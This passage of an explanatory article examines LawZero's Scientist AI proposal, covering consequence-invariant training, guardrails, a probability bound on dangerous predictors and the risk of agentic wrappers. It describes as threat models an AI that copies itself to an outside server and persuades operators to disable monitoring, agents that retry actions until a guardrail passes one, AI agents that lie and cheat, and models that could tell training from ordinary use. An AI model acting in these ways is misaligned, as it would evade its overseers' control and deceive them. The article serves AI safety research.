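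This comparison treats silence as the safe choice. If Harbour Bank really is failing, silence may let more people deposit their savings there. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

### What the training forbids

Bengio blames much of the lying and cheating by current AI agents on training that rewards them for results. *Consequence-invariant training* removes such rewards. It forbids developers to reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its published answers.

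| Developers may | Developers may not |
|---|---|
| Train the predictor to forecast what would happen if it announced 13 per cent | Reward it because its announcement had good results |
| Choose between saved versions by how well they fit the fixed data | Choose between them by their errors on events after release |
| Add later events to the data for a new training run | Feed those events back into the current run |
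| Let the guardrail block a harmful answer | Train the predictor to prefer answers that prevent harm |

The last row applies even though the whole system is meant to prevent harm. A predictor that changed its forecasts to prevent bank runs would have a goal, and people could no longer take its forecasts at face value. The guardrail can block an answer without giving the predictor any reason to change it.

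The rule would exclude the selection process that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to steer, but it may be hard to follow over many years. New training runs can include events that earlier forecasts influenced, so the data may gradually come to fit those forecasts, as happened to the man who kept following predictions about himself. LawZero will also want to learn from its products' failures. If it keeps the designs that do well with customers and drops the others, it will be selecting predictors by their consequences. Bengio and colleagues say that the results of deployment must not shape the choice of future predictors, but that would be hard for any organisation with customers.

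The rule can also be stated mathematically. If we swap two futures that are equally likely under the prior and leave the past unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. Training therefore can't favour a predictor for bringing about one of those futures rather than the other.

One of their examples concerns a counter that moves one step up or down a number line at a time. It moves up with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as this is between 0.25 and 0.75, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the counter towards 10 by announcing 0.75 whenever the counter is below 10, including at 5 and −5, and 0.25 whenever it is above. But swapping up and down also swaps 5 and −5. A predictor that treats the two directions alike and announces 0.75 at 5 therefore has to announce 0.25 at −5, so it can't steer towards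 10 from both places.

The same predictor could still steer towards 0, because that behaviour looks identical after the swap. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They add that the mathematical condition is hard to check from a system's answers, and that exactly how it relates to the plainer rule is still an open question.

### Choosing between forecasts that would come true

Training can leave the predictor with no reason to influence events, but its answers will still influence them. The design therefore treats each published answer as an action from outside. Announcing that Harbour Bank has a 90 per cent chance of failing may change how many people queue at the bank tomorrow, though it does not alter last year's accounts. The predictor has to forecast such effects for any figure the system might announce.

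The system then looks for a self-consistent forecast, and it may find several. Ordinary code outside the predictor chooses among them by criteria that people have written down and audited. It may pick the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. For example, if forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a bank run would each be accurate once published, the code could publish 10 per cent.

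In the March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing between accurate answers in a way that ignores the consequences, and Heitzig's set-valued answers also take the choice away from the oracle. The July paper allows the consequences to be considered, but only in code that people can inspect. This seems a good answer to the worry that a capable predictor would use this choice to bring about what it prefers. It also means that only one part of the system aims at accuracy, because the criteria for choosing between accurate answers reflect what somebody wants.

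If no figure is self-consistent, the code may publish one that comes close. In the case of the unsafe bridge, a forecast of 5 per cent closes it and is wrong by 5 points. A forecast of 4.9 per cent leaves it open, with an 8 per cent chance of an accident, and is wrong by only 3.1 points. Code that only minimized error would therefore leave people driving over an unsafe bridge. The guardrail would not block this if the city would also have kept the bridge open without a forecast. Somebody would have to write a rule that puts safety ahead of consistency, which the paper permits.

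### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly would have no hidden aim, but real training never achieves an exact match. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a *dangerous* predictor instead. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of the named harm by more than a limit the designers set, compared with a system that never answers.

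They concentrate on harms that require many mistakes to fit together. For example, an AI that copied itself to an outside server and persuaded its operators to switch off their monitoring would need its guardrail to misjudge one step after another. A predictor with random errors would be very unlikely to make exactly those mistakes, and training gives it no reward for making them. The argument leads to this bound:

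Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting predictors into *loss bands*. The predictors in a band have about the same training loss, so they disagree with the posterior by about the same amount overall. **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

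Here is how the bound works with invented numbers:

| | Low-loss band | High-loss band |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share before training | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Factor by which training increases it | 50 | 200 |
| Dangerous share after training | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Chance that training ends in this band | 90% | 10% |

The probability of a dangerous predictor is then 0.9/20,000 + 0.1/50,000, or about 1 in 21,000. The bound is deliberately cautious. It multiplies the worse figure from each of the first two rows, 200 and 1 in 1,000,000, which gives 1 in 5,000. But if 1 predictor in 100 had been dangerous before training, the bound would have been 2, which is uninformative because no probability is greater than 1.

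The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the argument lies in the premises:

| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous share in each band by at most C_bad | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is small for serious harms | Argued, because such harms need coordinated errors |
| C_bad is small | Argued, because training gives no signal that favours danger |
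| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use | Assumed; developers must check it for each use |
| Plain statements keep their intended meaning outside science and mathematics | Argued; developers must test it |

The assumption about the whole period of use is demanding because small risks can add up. An answer that adds 0.05 to the log-odds of a disaster is within a limit of 0.1 per answer. But if the effects add together, a hundred such answers add 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowance of risk among the answers.

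### Do the errors have to be independent?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R_shell might be with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users who were well at the start. They suppose that this requires the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If only 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^-20,000.

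They stress that the example is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The real mistakes might be far from independent. For example, a predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could make most of the 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If 1 predictor in 1,000 had this blind spot, and it were enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 1 in 1,000.

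The paper's training method offers some protection against this. It requires a minimum share of questions about safety, so a broad misunderstanding of flattery would raise the loss. Such a misunderstanding would probably also conflict with what the predictor had learned from other records about flattery. But Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate of how rare harmful errors are could be badly wrong if those errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. The argument is therefore much stronger against a plot that needs thousands of separate lies than against a simple mistake with many consequences.

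Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could test the claim that R_shell is small by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. A simpler result does not depend on C_bad being small. The system becomes safe as the predictor approaches the exact posterior, provided that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. This result does not rule out a dangerous predictor earlier in training.

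### What the safety argument leaves out

The bound covers only hidden aims in the predictor itself, not mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. If the data contain no evidence that a new chemical is poisonous, even the exact posterior may rate it as harmless. The bound would not reveal this error, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimates.

People could also misuse an honest predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and let the public ask only about facts. A user could not ask, for example, how an expert chemist in the user's position would make LSD. Another copy of Scientist AI would screen questions for likely harm. The researchers are optimistic that these measures would be enough for a safe public service, but the July paper's proof does not cover misuse or deliberate attacks on the system.

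The proof also assumes a neutral prior and neutral data. Someone could build a preference into the posterior by choosing either one to favour an outcome, and a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would then share that preference. The proof does not cover systems in which several predictors influence one another.

Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think a rougher definition is enough here, because only the guardrail uses it and nothing trains the predictor to exploit its gaps. Moral claims enter the data as records of what people said, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the predictor will discover which are true.

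The design only partly addresses the problem of latent knowledge, since an accurate network could contain information about the theft from the vault that its answers don't reveal. Throughout training, Scientist AI keeps "The diamond is in the vault" separate from "A guard would say that the diamond is in the vault". A plain statement of fact has to help explain many kinds of record. For example, Harbour Bank's inability to pay would explain the blogger's post, a supplier's unpaid invoice and readings from empty cash machines. A hidden variable that actually meant "people say that the bank cannot pay" would explain the post but not the cash machines, so training should favour the intended meaning.

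This is a plausible reason to expect a direct translator instead of a human simulator, at least where measurements exist. It is weaker where the data contain only what people said. The predictor might also contain information that it can't express in words, which would then never appear in the explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden information becomes dangerous only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about safety, so the argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

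### Can hidden goals arise without a reward for them?

A network trained only to predict could develop an internal planner with its own goal, just as the game-playing agent came to collect keys for their own sake. It could then predict well because doing so serves that goal. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a network would still have to make a rare pattern of errors to do harm, and that nothing in the training would push it towards that pattern.

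R_shell depends on the share of dangerous predictors among networks found by drawing weights at random until the loss is very low. If somebody found a superhuman predictor this way, few people would trust it just because no training process had given it bad motives. Nobody has measured the share of dangerous predictors among highly capable networks. We can learn little about it from random networks with a high loss, which plausibly have no coherent goal because they can hardly do anything coherent.

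Hubinger and colleagues raised a related worry, that a predictor might explain its data as the output of a hostile AI. Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor can assign probability to this explanation without adopting the AI's aims. If the evidence supported the explanation, the predictor should expect the AI to do harm, so its estimates of risk would rise and the guardrail would withhold more answers. That seems the right way for the predictor to fail, since it would be less useful but still honest.

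Some critics doubt that predictors and agents are as distinct as LawZero suggests. Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and they say that a classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference. But a classifier can rate chess moves by how often they lead to a win. Anyone who always plays the top-rated move will then play strong chess, even though the program has only classified moves.

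The two programs still differ, because the classifier would give a move the same rating even if its user planned to ignore the advice or lose on purpose. An agent with the goal of making its user win would change its advice to suit the user's habits, and might exaggerate to get a good move played. This readiness to work around people to reach a goal is what makes a powerful agent worrying. An accurate classifier doesn't have it, but the person or program that acts on the ratings may.

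### The pressure to add an agent

A few lines of code could turn Scientist AI into part of an agent. The code would list possible plans, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to make a profit, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The whole system would then pursue profit even though the predictor had no stake in it.

Businesses would have good reason to write this code. If an employee needs five minutes to read each recommendation, a company that makes 1,000 decisions a day pays for about 83 hours of reading daily. Letting the software act would save the work of about ten people, and the company's competitors would have the same incentive. The incentive would be stronger if a pure predictor also needed more computing power than an agent to reach the same level of skill.

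Bengio and colleagues would allow agents, but they want the goals to be in code that people can read and audit, with the predictor checking every action. They think the predictor can stay honest while the surrounding code searches databases, runs simulations or directs another AI. A company could then compete without training goals into a network where nobody can find them.

Readable goals are an advantage, but a search through many plans creates a problem that the bound doesn't cover. If a program considers 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail wrongly approves 1 per cent of them, ten get through. If those ten are profitable because they cut corners, a program that picks the most profitable approved plan will probably pick one of them. The search finds the predictor's errors even though they are scattered and serve no goal. The same thing happens when a capable AI agent tries many versions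 of an action until the guardrail lets one pass. The paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work, although protecting people from agents is one of the main uses LawZero has in mind.

### Learning without experiments

A predictor that never acts must rely on the data it receives. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Scientist AI would average their predictions and would have no drive to find out which is right. If one theory predicts that a new drug helps 90 per cent of patients and the other predicts 10 per cent, it would keep giving the next patient a 50 per cent chance of being helped, indefinitely.

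Scientist AI has no stake in outcomes, which makes it safer than the knowledge-seeking agent that breaks a dam to see how a town reacts. It is also less useful for that reason to a scientist who wants to know whether a drug works. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that a system can use its probabilities to design experiments without wanting to carry them out. Treating one patient with the drug would yield, on average, about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. If the treatment worked, the predicted chance that it would work for the next patient would rise to 82 per cent. Scientist AI could compare this trial with others, and people could decide whether any of them was ethical.

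The division of labour would work well where experiments are slow and expensive anyway, but less well for skills that depend on thousands of quick attempts, such as learning how unfamiliar software behaves. For these skills, Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding code to use tools, as long as the results only help to answer the current question. If a component learns which tools to use, its measure of success should be a lower training loss. That is uncomfortably close to the goal of the oracle that tried to acquire more hardware. A component that can only search a library is probably harmless, but one that can rent computers or contact people would need much stricter limits.

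### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero had US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million two months later, when the Gates Foundation gave it a grant, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

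The published work consists mostly of designs and arguments. The July paper lists requirements for the contextualizing software but does not give a finished method for meeting them. It also says that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, which may already have learned to imitate people's goals, so LawZero can't simply adapt a capable model that another developer has released. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. As of November 2026, LawZero does not seem to have published results from a working Scientist AI.

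An experiment on LawZero's research page tested other developers' language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching parts off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model that notices this might be able to tell training from ordinary use. The result is a reason to worry about existing models, but it doesn't show whether LawZero's alternative works.

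The first working products are due in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026. They will first monitor AI systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. Researchers could test part of the idea sooner and more cheaply. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on contextualized data with their objective, and checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. They also propose asking a predictor about pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report what somebody said.
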